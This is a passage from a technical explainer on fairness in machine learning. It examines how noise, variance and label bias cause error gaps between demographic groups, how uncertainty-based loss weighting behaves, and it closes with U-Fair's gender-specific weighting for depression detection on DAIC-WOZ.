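| Variance | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Collect more records from group B |
| Total | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.12 | |

More than half of this gap comes from variance, so the hospital should start by collecting more records. Buying a new blood test for everyone would close at most a sixth of the gap, unless the test lowered group B's noise below group A's.

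If the groups' noise floors differ, a model can close the gap only with new information or with added bias or variance. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 80% for group A and 90% for group B. With the existing features, a model can equalise accuracy only by making more mistakes on group B, which does not help group A. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in medicine, at least until someone has tried to collect better data.

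Loss weights act most directly on bias. When one model cannot fit all groups well, as with the shared prediction of 0.70 for groups whose true rates were 0.5 and 0.9, the weights determine which group it fits better. The weights add no records or features, so they cannot lower a noise floor. A large weight on a few records can also increase variance, because the model then depends heavily on who happened to be in the data.

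### Learning curves for each group

To find out which cause dominates, Chen and colleagues train the classifier on samples of increasing size and plot each group's loss. They fit the curve

L(n) = αn^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of records and δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose two groups each have 400 records and a loss of 0.15. If the first group's curve is 1/√n + 0.10, its loss will fall to 0.11 with 10,000 records. If the second group's curve is 0.2/√n + 0.14, its loss will only fall to 0.142, so collecting records would be a waste of money.

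The remaining loss δ combines noise with any bias that more data would not remove. A more flexible model can help separate them. The noise floor is the same for both models, so any decrease in δ comes from lower bias.

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, and wrongly labelled 11.1% of the other men and 3.3% of the other women as high earners. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records reduced the gap in miss rates by 40%. The fitted curves predicted that with unlimited records, gaps of about 4 percentage points in miss rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain. The gap in false positive rates is already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

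One method estimated the lowest achievable error rate at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Men's incomes were therefore harder to predict, yet the classifier missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. Few women in the data are high earners. A group with few positive cases can have a low overall error rate but a poor true positive rate, as group B did in the sepsis example.

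The gap was also concentrated in certain jobs. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help.

Group size alone did not reliably predict loss in their second test, which used the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict deaths. Hispanic patients had the lowest loss, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third test, on book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and the researchers estimated that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the whole gap.

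These diagnoses depend on extrapolation, because the falling part of the curve usually dominates at realistic sample sizes and makes δ hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues also left biased labels out of their analysis, so a group whose doctors often record the wrong diagnosis would appear to have a high noise floor.

### Equalising only epistemic errors

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) argue in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* that fairness methods should equalise only the errors that come from epistemic uncertainty, and leave alone errors due to noise because nobody can reduce them. They warn that a method that equalises all errors may change decisions about people whose cases are clear.

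One way to find epistemic errors is to look for classifiers that are about equally accurate but disagree. In one example, two classifiers are both 80% accurate but give different answers for 29% of people. The first has a false positive rate 32 percentage points higher for one group, and the second has a rate 25 points higher for the other group. Choosing between them on accuracy would be arbitrary, but the choice determines which group is worse off.

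The procedure begins with the most accurate classifier and searches for others that are nearly as accurate but decide some cases differently. Ali and colleagues call a case "ambiguous" if any two of these classifiers disagree about it. (The word is confusing here, since they mean epistemic uncertainty, so "disputed" is clearer.) For each new decision, the system picks one of the classifiers at random. It sets the probabilities *w* to minimise

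| Σ w(θ) [Err₁(θ) − Err₀(θ)] |,

where Err₁ and Err₀ are the two groups' error rates on disputed cases under classifier θ. With gaps of +0.32 and −0.25, using the first classifier 44% of the time and the second 56% of the time would make the expected gap zero.

The next table shows their results on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Each gap is the false positive rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. The conventional method equalises all errors.

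| | All cases | Undisputed cases | Disputed cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifier | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Conventional fairness method | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The conventional method made the groups nearly equal overall by creating a large gap in the opposite direction among disputed cases. Ali and colleagues' method nearly removed the gap among disputed cases, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were still 14 points more likely to get a false positive. The conventional method also did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The case for their method is stronger on New York police stops, where equalising all false positives reduced accuracy from 75% to 65%. Their method kept accuracy at 73%, but only reduced the gap among disputed cases from 0.25 to 0.18.

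The method assumes that the available classifiers are flexible enough for the data. The main experiments used only linear classifiers, so the procedure could easily have misclassified their shared errors as noise. The number of errors that count as epistemic, and therefore as worth equalising, also depended heavily on how exhaustive the search was. One version marked 12% of COMPAS cases as disputed, while a more exhaustive version, used for the table, marked 50%.

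### Noise from poor measurement and biased labels

A more basic objection is that some noise results from treating one group worse. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical models, cites research on a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it. The error was in the choice of label, so agreement between classifiers trained on that label would not have revealed it.

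Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study labels that are wrong more often for one group. They describe each group's label noise by the probability ε⁺ that a truly positive case is labeled negative and the probability ε⁻ that a truly negative case is labeled positive. Their real examples include diagnoses, which are less accurate for women, and crime records. People of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, but some US states have imprisoned Black men on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate for white men.

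Suppose groups A and B each have 40 ill and 60 healthy patients, and a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. Suppose also that doctors overlook the illness in half of group B's ill patients, so ε⁺ is 0.5. The records then list 80 of group B's patients as healthy. The classifier flags 22 of them, so its false positive rate measured against the records is 27.5%. A developer who trusts the records will see a bias against group B. Reducing the rate to 10% would mean flagging fewer patients in group B, and some of those no longer flagged would be ill patients whom the doctors had missed.

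Overlooked diagnoses also raise the aleatoric estimate. If 90% of patients with certain features are ill, correct labels have an entropy of 0.33 nats. If half of the illnesses in group B are overlooked, only 45% of its patients with those features have a positive label, and the entropy rises to 0.69 nats. Group B then looks about twice as noisy. Under Ali and colleagues' proposal, the resulting errors would probably count as aleatoric, so nobody would try to equalise them.

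Wang, Liu and Levy prove that enforcing equal true positive rates can make a classifier useless when one group's labels are noisier than another's. Suppose two groups are identical, except that one has correct labels and the other has some labels flipped at random. Some people labelled "ill" in the second group are really healthy, so any informative classifier will appear to have a lower true positive rate there. The measured rates can be equal only if the classifier flags healthy people as often as ill ones.

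They saw a milder version of this on Adult after flipping 30% of women's labels. When they required equal true positive rates, men's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, although they had not changed the men's labels, and women's fell from 91.6% to 88.3%. The paper also gives a formula for the true gap that remains when the recorded rates are equal, but its proof assumes that the classifier's output gives no information about the true label beyond what the recorded label gives. A classifier that detects illnesses the doctors missed violates that assumption, so the formula is less reliable than the basic warning.

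If the flip rates are known, training can correct for them. For a case with a positive label, Wang, Liu and Levy replace the ordinary loss ℓ with

[(1 − ε⁻) ℓ(positive) − ε⁺ ℓ(negative)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

and they use the mirror image for a negative label. On average over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. In group B, where ε⁺ is 0.5 and ε⁻ is 0, a patient with a positive label contributes twice the usual positive loss minus the negative loss. The remaining ill patients therefore count for more, to make up for those the doctors overlooked. Reducing the whole group's weight because its labels are noisy would do the opposite. The correction does need a good estimate of the flip rates for each group, and ordinary records rarely provide one.

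Noise in the features can hurt one group more than another even when it is equally large for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) explains that random measurement error flattens the relationship a model learns, pulling its predictions towards the population average. If the learned slope is three-quarters of the true one, predictions for a group whose true values average 4 units above the population's will be 1 unit too low on average. For a group whose average is close to the population's, the average error from this effect will be almost zero. Measuring the same features more precisely would reduce the disparity.

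Sometimes the groups themselves differ. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) considers groups whose ill patients differ in disease severity. If one group tends to have milder disease, its cases will be harder to detect even with perfect labels. Forcing a network to represent both groups identically would make it represent patients with different severity in the same way, and the resulting loss of accuracy may fall entirely on one group.

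*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) attributes its larger errors for older patients to other illnesses, competing risks of death and more varied courses of the disease, and calls the predictions "inherently less precise". This explanation is plausible, but a shortage of similar patients or a poorly fitting model could produce the same errors. Learning curves for each age group would help to distinguish between these causes.

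### Aleatoric discrimination

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, ask how much any fairness method could achieve with the data as they are. They calculate the highest accuracy possible for each permitted gap between groups, assuming unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the population. They use the resulting curve, the fairness Pareto frontier, to measure aleatoric discrimination. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between an actual classifier and this frontier.

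In the earlier example, the best accuracies were 80% for group A and 90% for group B. If the groups are the same size, the frontier is at 85% overall accuracy when any gap is allowed and at 80% when accuracy must be equal. The size of this drop depends on the fairness criterion. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of an individual case and involves no such criterion. If both groups had a best accuracy of 80%, there would be plenty of aleatoric uncertainty, but requiring equal accuracy would not lower overall accuracy.

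Epistemic discrimination can come from a poor choice of model or training method as well as from a lack of data. Collecting better features can reduce aleatoric discrimination, just as it can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

The frontier is hard to calculate because it involves every possible classifier. Wang, Gao and colleagues instead search over the possible true and false positive rates for each group, and rule out combinations that the features are not informative enough to support. This gives an upper limit on the frontier. Existing fairness methods give a lower limit, so if the two limits are close, those methods have little room to improve.

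On Adult and COMPAS, two of the best existing methods came very close to the upper limit for equalised odds. The researchers conclude that developing new methods for these datasets brings diminishing returns. But to imitate unlimited data, they trained each classifier on the whole dataset and drew the test cases from the same data. The result therefore does not show how well fairness methods cope with a group that has few records.

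To see what the methods could not fix, the researchers deleted feature values at random and replaced each one with the feature's most common value. They always deleted 10% of the values for men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS, but 10%, 50% or 70% for women and Black defendants. As the imbalance grew, the frontier fell, and so did the accuracy that a leading fairness method could reach at a given level of fairness. The method could still narrow the gap between groups, but only with a substantial loss of overall accuracy. Similarly, a loss weight may bring a classifier closer to the frontier, but it cannot raise the frontier, which requires finding the missing values.

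### Comparing uncertainty between groups

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing the groups' uncertainty as well as their error rates. They average the aleatoric or epistemic estimates within each group, divide one average by the other, and count a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair.

On one artificial dataset, a classifier was 95% accurate for both groups and missed 5% of positive cases in both. Its false positive rates were 6% and 5%. It was fair by these measures, but its average aleatoric estimate was 0.493 for the first group and 0.105 for the second, a ratio of 4.68. Kuzucu and colleagues use this result to show that equal error rates do not guarantee equal uncertainty. They also show that similar uncertainty does not guarantee similar accuracy, using a third dataset where the aleatoric ratio was 1.04 but the accuracies were 74%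 and 93%.

The example proves their logical point, but 0.493 cannot be the first group's true noise. The maximum on this scale is 0.5, so the network must have given most cases in that group a probability near one half, although it was right 95% of the time. The data-generating formulas also place the group's two classes in regions that do not overlap, so there was almost no real ambiguity. The network was underconfident about the first group, whose points lay closer to the class boundary. Dividing the group's loss by this estimate would have reduced its weight for no good reason.

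Kuzucu and colleagues' results on real data are more informative. D-Vlog contains features from YouTube videos of people with and without depression, and its creators cut every video at 596 seconds. Depressed women's videos averaged 667 seconds and depressed men's 583, so the women's videos lost more footage. With audio alone, accuracy was 63% for women and 75% for men, and the aleatoric ratio was 1.32. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the women's higher uncertainty to the cuts. If they are right, the noise came from how the dataset was prepared, and longer clips could reduce it.

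But when the network used both audio and video, the aleatoric ratio was 1.00, even though accuracy was 59% for women and 73% for men. The measure can therefore miss a large difference as well as show a false one. On COMPAS, the estimates also changed with the number of neurons in the network, but the order of the groups did not. Kuzucu and colleagues note that developers could train a network to make the groups' estimates equal without necessarily changing the real uncertainty.

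*Are you sure?* (2025) applies a similar idea to content moderation by comparing how uncertain language models are about the judgements of different groups of annotators. Even some models that scored best on a standard accuracy measure were more uncertain for certain groups. Such a result can show developers where to look for a problem, but not whether the cause is noise, scarce data or the model.

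### What bias mitigation does to uncertainty estimates

Methods that even out error rates can also change the uncertainty estimates. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) compares an ordinary network with one trained on equal numbers of images from each group and one trained with GroupDRO, a form of minimax group training. It then sets aside the most uncertain predictions and checks the rest. If the uncertainty estimates work well for both groups, accuracy should rise and the gap between them should shrink as more predictions are set aside.

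For skin lesions, the gap in accuracy between patients under 60 and older patients was 1.9 percentage points with the ordinary network, 0.6 with balanced data and 1.2 with GroupDRO. But as the researchers set aside uncertain predictions, the gap shrank for the ordinary network and grew for the one trained on balanced data. The latter apparently made confident mistakes more often on one age group than the other, and a doctor who reviewed only its uncertain cases would not have caught them.

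For squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, balancing narrowed the accuracy gap between older and younger patients from 29 points to 4 by lowering accuracy for both groups, from 83% to 17% for older patients and from 54% to 21% for younger ones. These figures are based on only 24 test images per group.

GroupDRO did best at predicting scores on a test for Alzheimer's disease, where its errors were lower and the gap between groups shrank as the researchers removed uncertain cases. For outlining brain tumours, it did about as well as the ordinary network. In all three tasks, the balanced network trained on far fewer images (8,332 instead of 18,850 for skin lesions) because the researchers discarded images from the larger group. This shortage of data may have damaged its uncertainty estimates more than the balancing itself did.

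Mehta and colleagues measured total uncertainty for the two classification tasks, so their results do not show whether the aleatoric or the epistemic part changed. This distinction matters to a developer who sets loss weights from aleatoric estimates. Training with those weights changes the network, which may then give different aleatoric estimates for the same patients, so the developer should check the estimates again after applying the weights.

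## Learned noise terms as loss weights

A developer can learn the noise and the weights together instead of re-estimating the noise after every change of weights. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, make the noise a parameter that training adjusts along with the others. They designed the method for networks that learn several tasks at once, and Cheong and colleagues later adapted it to demographic groups.

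### One noise constant per task

A network trained on several tasks usually shares most of its layers between them and minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Results depend heavily on the weights, and each attempt at tuning them by hand can take days. Kendall and colleagues instead give each task one noise constant σ, which is the same for every input.

For a task that predicts a quantity, they assume that the label *y* equals the network's prediction *f* plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Minus the logarithm of the label's probability is then, apart from a constant,

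(y − f)² / 2σ² + log σ.

This is Kendall and Gal's formula for a single input, but with one σ for the whole task. If the errors on different tasks are independent, these terms simply add up. For two tasks with squared errors L₁ and L₂, training minimises

L₁/2σ₁² + L₂/2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

Here 1/(2σ²) is each task's weight. Without the log σ terms, training would quickly push all the weights to zero, since that is the easiest way to make the weighted sum small.

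Classification has no squared error, so Kendall and colleagues divide the network's scores by σ² before the softmax. This makes σ² a temperature, as in temperature scaling. If L is the ordinary cross-entropy, computed from the undivided scores, the new loss is exactly

L/σ² + log [ Σ exp(f_c/σ²) / (Σ exp f_c)^(1/σ²) ],

where f_c is the score for class *c* and the sums run over all classes. They then assume that

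(1/σ) Σ exp(f_c/σ²) ≈ (Σ exp f_c)^(1/σ²),

which turns the awkward second term into log σ and leaves L/σ² + log σ.

The two sides of the approximation are equal when σ is 1, but can differ considerably for other values. For example, if the scores are 4 and 0 and σ² is 4, the exact second term is 0.31, while log σ is 0.69. Kendall and colleagues report that the simplification also improved their results.

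The simplification changes what σ means, though. Under the exact formula, a network could double both its scores and σ² without changing any predicted probability, so the data would not determine σ. Under the simplified formula, the data do determine σ, but through the size of the loss. The interpretation of σ as noise is therefore weaker for a classifier than for a network that predicts a quantity.

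### Road scenes

Kendall and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. One network labeled every pixel with a class such as "road" or "car" (semantics), identified the individual object each pixel belonged to (instances), and estimated depth. The table gives their results at reduced resolution. The semantics score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, so higher is better.

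| | Semantics (overlap) | Instances (error in pixels) | Depth (error in pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| One network, equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| One network, best fixed weights found | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| One network, learned noise | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Learned weights did slightly better than the fixed weights and needed no search. Kendall and colleagues suggest they did better because the search for fixed weights tried only a limited set, and because learned weights can change during training.

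The loss weights changed substantially during training. On the full-size images, the learned variances after 500 training steps were 0.60 for semantics, 62.5 for instances and 13.5 for depth. The weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so their ratio was about 23 : 0.22 : 1. By the end of training, the variances had fallen to 0.075, 20.4 and 3.25, and the ratio was about 43 : 0.16 : 1. Part of the difference between the tasks' weights comes from units, since the learned variance for a distance depends on whether it is measured in metres or millimetres.

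The fall in the variances is harder to reconcile with aleatoric uncertainty. The estimated noise for semantics fell by a factor of eight during training, although the photographs did not become any less ambiguous. Kendall and colleagues explain that the error and the uncertainty decrease as the model gets better at a task. This is a sensible account of the learned σ, but it means that σ measures current error rather than ambiguity in the photographs.

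### Solving for the constant

Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, work out the value that σ moves towards. For classification, they set the derivative of L/σ² + log σ to zero:

−2L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = 2L.

The weight 1/σ² is therefore 1/(2L). For squared error, the best σ² is L and the weight is 1/(2σ²), which again comes to 1/(2L). Putting σ² = 2L back into the classification loss gives ½ + ½ log 2L for each task. Apart from constants, training then minimises

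½ log L₁ + ½ log L₂ + …,

which is the same as minimising the product of the losses.

The same weighting can be applied to two demographic groups instead of tasks. If group A has an average loss of 0.4 and group B an average loss of 0.8, the learned variances are 0.8 and 1.6. The weights are then 1.25 for group A and 0.625 for group B, so group B, which does worse, gets half the weight of group A.

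Group B's loss of 0.8 is twice group A's loss of 0.4, so group B gets half the weight, whatever the reason for its loss. If the noise floors are 0.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B, each group has an excess loss of 0.1, and there may be a case for reducing group B's weight. If both noise floors are 0.3, group B has an excess loss of 0.5, which better training or more records could remove. The weights are 1.25 and 0.625 in both cases because the formula contains only the total loss. Cheong and colleagues describe σ both as a task's aleatoric uncertainty and as a sign of its difficulty, and the second fits the formula better.

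Kirchdorfer and colleagues confirmed this with a small network and simulated data with known noise levels. When the target function was simple, σ came close to the true noise with only 100 training points. With a more complex function and 100 points, σ was about 0.82 whether the true standard deviation of the noise was 0 or 0.3. Even with ten million points, σ was 0.17 for data with no noise. In an extended study, *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning* (2026), Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues conclude that σ also captures epistemic uncertainty, so a task can get too little weight in training merely because the network has difficulty fitting it.

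The logarithms also determine which trade-offs between groups count as progress. A 10% reduction in loss is worth the same for either group, although it is 0.04 for group A and 0.08 for group B. Starting from losses of 0.4 and 0.8, suppose that training can reach one of two outcomes:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.320 |
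| Outcome 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.315 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.315 |

Both outcomes lower the product by the same amount, so the rule rates them equally, although the first widens the gap and raises the total loss. Equal weights would favour the second. The rule rewards proportional improvement, so it narrows a gap only when the worse-off group is easier to improve in percentage terms.

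Kendall and colleagues wondered whether learning several tasks is an ill-posed problem without a stated higher-level goal. A developer's goal might be equal error rates, but nothing in this loss represents that goal.

### The case for the rule

The rule is still useful when many of a task's labels are wrong, because the task's loss stays high and its weight falls without anyone having to know in advance which labels are bad. *Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (2026) uses the rule for this purpose in a network that scores liver tissue for fat, swollen cells and inflammation. The paper also gives class imbalance and difficulty as reasons, which is less convincing, since a difficult task with clean labels may need more weight.

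Direct evidence of robustness to noise is limited. *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (Subedi, 2026) compared several methods on eight simulated tasks with added noise. Kendall and colleagues' rule had the highest average score, 0.659. PCGrad, which adjusts updates that pull the network in conflicting directions, scored 0.656, and Subedi's own method scored 0.641. These scores are averages of three runs, and the comparison did not include a baseline with equal weights.

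The other main argument is that the rule adjusts for the scale of each loss. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 also multiplies the best σ² by 1,000, so the weighted loss stays the same. *TRACE* (2026), a model for heart recordings, uses the rule because one of its losses lies between 0.02 and 0.05 and the other between 4 and 8.

In practice, σ may not adapt quickly enough. In a test on indoor scenes, Kirchdorfer and colleagues multiplied one of three losses by 10,000 and another by 0.1. With a small network, the learned rule's average performance fell from slightly better than separate networks to about 42% worse. Calculating the weights directly from the current losses avoided the problem. In Subedi's tests, rescaling the losses by factors of up to 1,000 lowered the learned rule's score from 0.780 to 0.637. Subedi's own method, which confines σ to a range based on the current losses, stayed at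 about 0.78. Subedi also capped the size of updates ten times more tightly for the learned rule, which may explain some of the difference.

The scale argument hardly applies to demographic groups. A sepsis classifier uses the same cross-entropy, in the same units, for group A and group B. If one group's loss is twice the other's, the network predicts worse for that group, and scaling the losses to remove the difference hides the problem the developer wants to fix. Only the argument about noisy labels applies to groups, and it requires that the higher loss come from noise.

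### Calculating the weights directly

Kendall and colleagues found that σ settled within about 100 training steps from a wide range of starting values. On indoor scenes, however, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that a poor starting value still affected the weights after about 100 passes through the data, a quarter of the training run. They therefore dropped the learned σ and weighted each loss L by the inverse of its current value, 1/L.

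Their preferred variant passes the inverse losses through a softmax with a temperature *T*:

wᵢ = exp(1/(T Lᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(1/(T Lⱼ)).

For losses of 0.4 and 0.8 and *T* = 2, group A gets 65% of the weight and group B gets 35%. A very high *T* makes the weights almost equal, but no value gives group B more than half.

The next table shows their results on street scenes, indoor scenes and photographs of faces, for which the network had to answer 40 yes-or-no questions such as whether the person is bald. The figures are average percentage changes relative to separate networks for each task, and lower is better. (The separate networks for the scenes were always the small type, so comparisons make sense only within a row.)

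| | Equal weights | Learned noise | Inverse loss | Softmax variant | Fixed weights found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, small network | 59.9 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Street scenes, large network | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Indoor scenes, small network | 4.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −5.3 |
| Indoor scenes, large network | −10.1 | −10.4 | −11.9 | −12.3 | −12.5 |
| Faces | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −4.0 | not feasible |

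The softmax variant beat learned noise in every comparison, including all experiments in the 2026 study. Fixed weights found by search sometimes did even better, but the search is impractical for 40 tasks. Differences between methods were much smaller in large networks. On indoor scenes, the best and worst methods tested were 13 points apart with the small network and about 3 with the large one. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that loss weights can lose their effect in networks able to fit all the data.

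The face dataset is the closest match to demographic groups, because all 40 of its tasks use the same type of loss. Learned noise terms did worse than equal weights on this dataset, which Kirchdorfer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The network soon fitted the training labels for some tasks almost perfectly, so their losses approached zero and their weights kept growing. Within 20 passes through the training data, the task about hats had about 14% of the total weight, compared with 2.5% under equal weighting. Performance on held-out faces peaked after about six passes, compared with 33 under equal weighting.

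A small demographic group could therefore get too little weight if the network has not yet learned it, or far too much if the network has memorised its few records. Calculating σ from held-out records would help with memorisation, but not with a group the network has yet to learn.

The softmax variant would be a risky choice for anyone concerned about the worst-off group, because it can give a task with a high loss very little weight. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tuned *T* separately for each dataset and network, with best values ranging from 2 to 100. Subedi fixed it at 2, and the worst of the eight simulated tasks then scored zero in every type of test. This is unsurprising, since with *T* = 2 and losses of 0.1 and 0.8, the formula gives the second task about 1% of the weight.

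Subedi's results on real data also show why an average across tasks isn't enough. On indoor scenes, learned noise improved two of the three tasks over fixed weights, but the overlap score for semantics fell from 0.341 to 0.281. On a biological dataset with 14 yes-or-no labels, where every task again uses the same type of loss, learned noise and fixed weights were practically tied at 0.431 and 0.430.

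### When each input has its own noise

The same problem appears within a single task when the network predicts a separate variance for each input. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve with almost no noise. The network fitted the curve within 100,000 updates when trained with ordinary squared error, but with a learned variance it still had not fitted part of the curve after ten million.

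The correct curve gives the lowest possible loss in both cases, so the problem is in the training process. At first the network can fit only some parts of the curve. It assigns a high variance to the rest, which reduces the weight of those points and slows their improvement further. Seitzer and colleagues call this "rich get richer". Suppose the network misses one point by 0.5 and another by 0.05. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is ten times as large at the first point as at the second. If each variance has adapted to its squared error, the gradient at the first point is only a tenth as large as at the second.

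This problem can affect the cases that matter most. In one of their tests, a network had to predict how an object would move in response to an agent's actions. It fitted the easy cases very accurately and gave a high variance to a long tail of difficult ones. The difficult cases captured the important physical interactions, and they were hard to learn rather than noisy.

Their correction multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when updating the network. The squared error then has a weight proportional to 1/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss. Setting it to 1 trains the predictions as plain squared error would, while the network still estimates the variance. With β = 0.5, a point with four times the variance gets half the weight instead of a quarter.

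On the moving-object task, β = 0.5 reduced the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as training with squared error (0.0068). On a robot-arm task, β = 0.5 reduced it from 0.00163 to 0.00096. But squared error was the most accurate method, or statistically tied for it, on all 12 standard datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the original loss. The results on these datasets give little reason to weight by noise for someone who wants only accurate predictions and no noise estimates.

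The models in these experiments predict quantities. In a classifier, noise on the scores of an individual case mainly reduces the influence of surprising labels, so the result does not transfer directly to that method. The result is more relevant to a noise constant for a whole group, which scales all of the group's losses. Applied to the two groups with losses of 0.4 and 0.8, β = 0.5 would give group B 71% of group A's weight instead of 50%, and β = 1 would make the weights equal. Seitzer and colleagues leave the choice of β to the developer, because it depends on whether the badly fitted cases are noisy or just difficult, which the developer cannot tell from the loss alone.

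## Separate noise weights for women and men in depression detection (U-Fair)

U-Fair, Cheong and colleagues' method for detecting depression, trains a network on eight tasks, one for each question on a depression questionnaire. It learns two noise constants for each task, one for women and one for men. A question whose answers are hard to predict for women can therefore lose weight for women and keep its weight for men.

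### Eight questions as eight tasks

The questionnaire is the PHQ-8, the eight-item version of the Patient Health Questionnaire. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has been bothered by lack of interest, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite problems, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, and unusually slow or restless movement. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depression.

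U-Fair adapts a network from Wei, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-modal Depression Estimation based on Sub-attentional Fusion*. The network receives a recorded interview in three forms: the person's voice, the positions of points on the face together with the direction of gaze, and the words spoken. A separate branch for each form detects short patterns and then tracks changes over time. Eight fusion layers combine the branches, each to predict the answer to one question, so the network can give more weight to the voice for the sleep question, for example, and to the words for the question about failure. The predicted answers add up to a total, which the usual threshold of 10 turns into a diagnosis.

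Wei and colleagues cut each interview into overlapping 60-second clips, which gave them about ten times as many training examples. Each clip is labelled with the questionnaire answers for the whole interview. This adds some label noise, because a depressed person may show no sign of depression for a minute.

They also use soft labels instead of marking a single answer as correct. They divide the scale from 0 to 3 into 32 steps, eight per answer, and spread each label over them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five steps. The loss measures how far the predicted curve is from the label's curve, and it penalizes large errors much more than near misses. Ignoring the ends of the scale, predicting the curve for "1" when the answer is "2" gives a loss of about 1.3, while predicting the curve for "0" when the answer is "3" gives about 11.5. The width of the curve is a guess about how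 uncertain the answers are. Wei and colleagues chose it by hand and used the same width for every question and person.

### Sixteen noise constants

The learned noise terms come on top of the soft labels. If L with subscripts *t* and *g* is the loss on question *t* for gender *g*, U-Fair minimises

½ Σ_g Σ_t [ L_tg / σ_tg² + log σ_tg ],

where *t* runs over the eight questions and *g* over women and men. This is the rule of Kendall, Gal and Cipolla with sixteen constants instead of eight, averaged over the two genders. Each weight 1/σ² still moves towards 1/(2L).

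U-Fair uses sixteen constants because depression may look different in women and men, making some symptoms harder to recognise in one gender. To see whether the constants help, Cheong and colleagues compare U-Fair with three alternatives: a network trained on a single task, a network trained on all eight questions with equal weights, and the ordinary rule with one noise constant per question.

### The interviews

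*Context Matters* (2026) points out that most research on detecting depression uses a single database of interviews between people and a virtual agent. U-Fair also uses this database, DAIC-WOZ, in which a researcher in another room controlled the agent, called Ellie. Cheong and colleagues list 100 men and 85 women in it. Their second dataset, E-DAIC, has 168 men and 103 women, but it is an extended version of DAIC-WOZ and so not a fully independent test.

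The complete DAIC-WOZ has 189 participants, with a standard split of 107 for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) gives the number of interviews by gender for the training and validation sets, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives it for the test set.

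| | Women | Depressed women | Men | Depressed men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44 | 17 (39%) | 63 | 14 (22%) |
| Validation | 19 | 7 (37%) | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Test | 24 | 7 (29%) | 23 | 7 (30%) |

Depression is much more common among women than men in the training set, but about equally common in both groups in the test set. A network that learned to treat being female as a sign of depression would do well on the training set and badly on the test set.

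### Narrower gaps, at women's expense

The next table compares U-Fair with the ordinary rule on DAIC-WOZ. As before, the ratios are women's rates divided by men's, and the accepted range is 0.80 to 1.20.

| | One noise constant per question | U-Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Demographic parity ratio | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Equal opportunity ratio | 1.70 | 1.46 |
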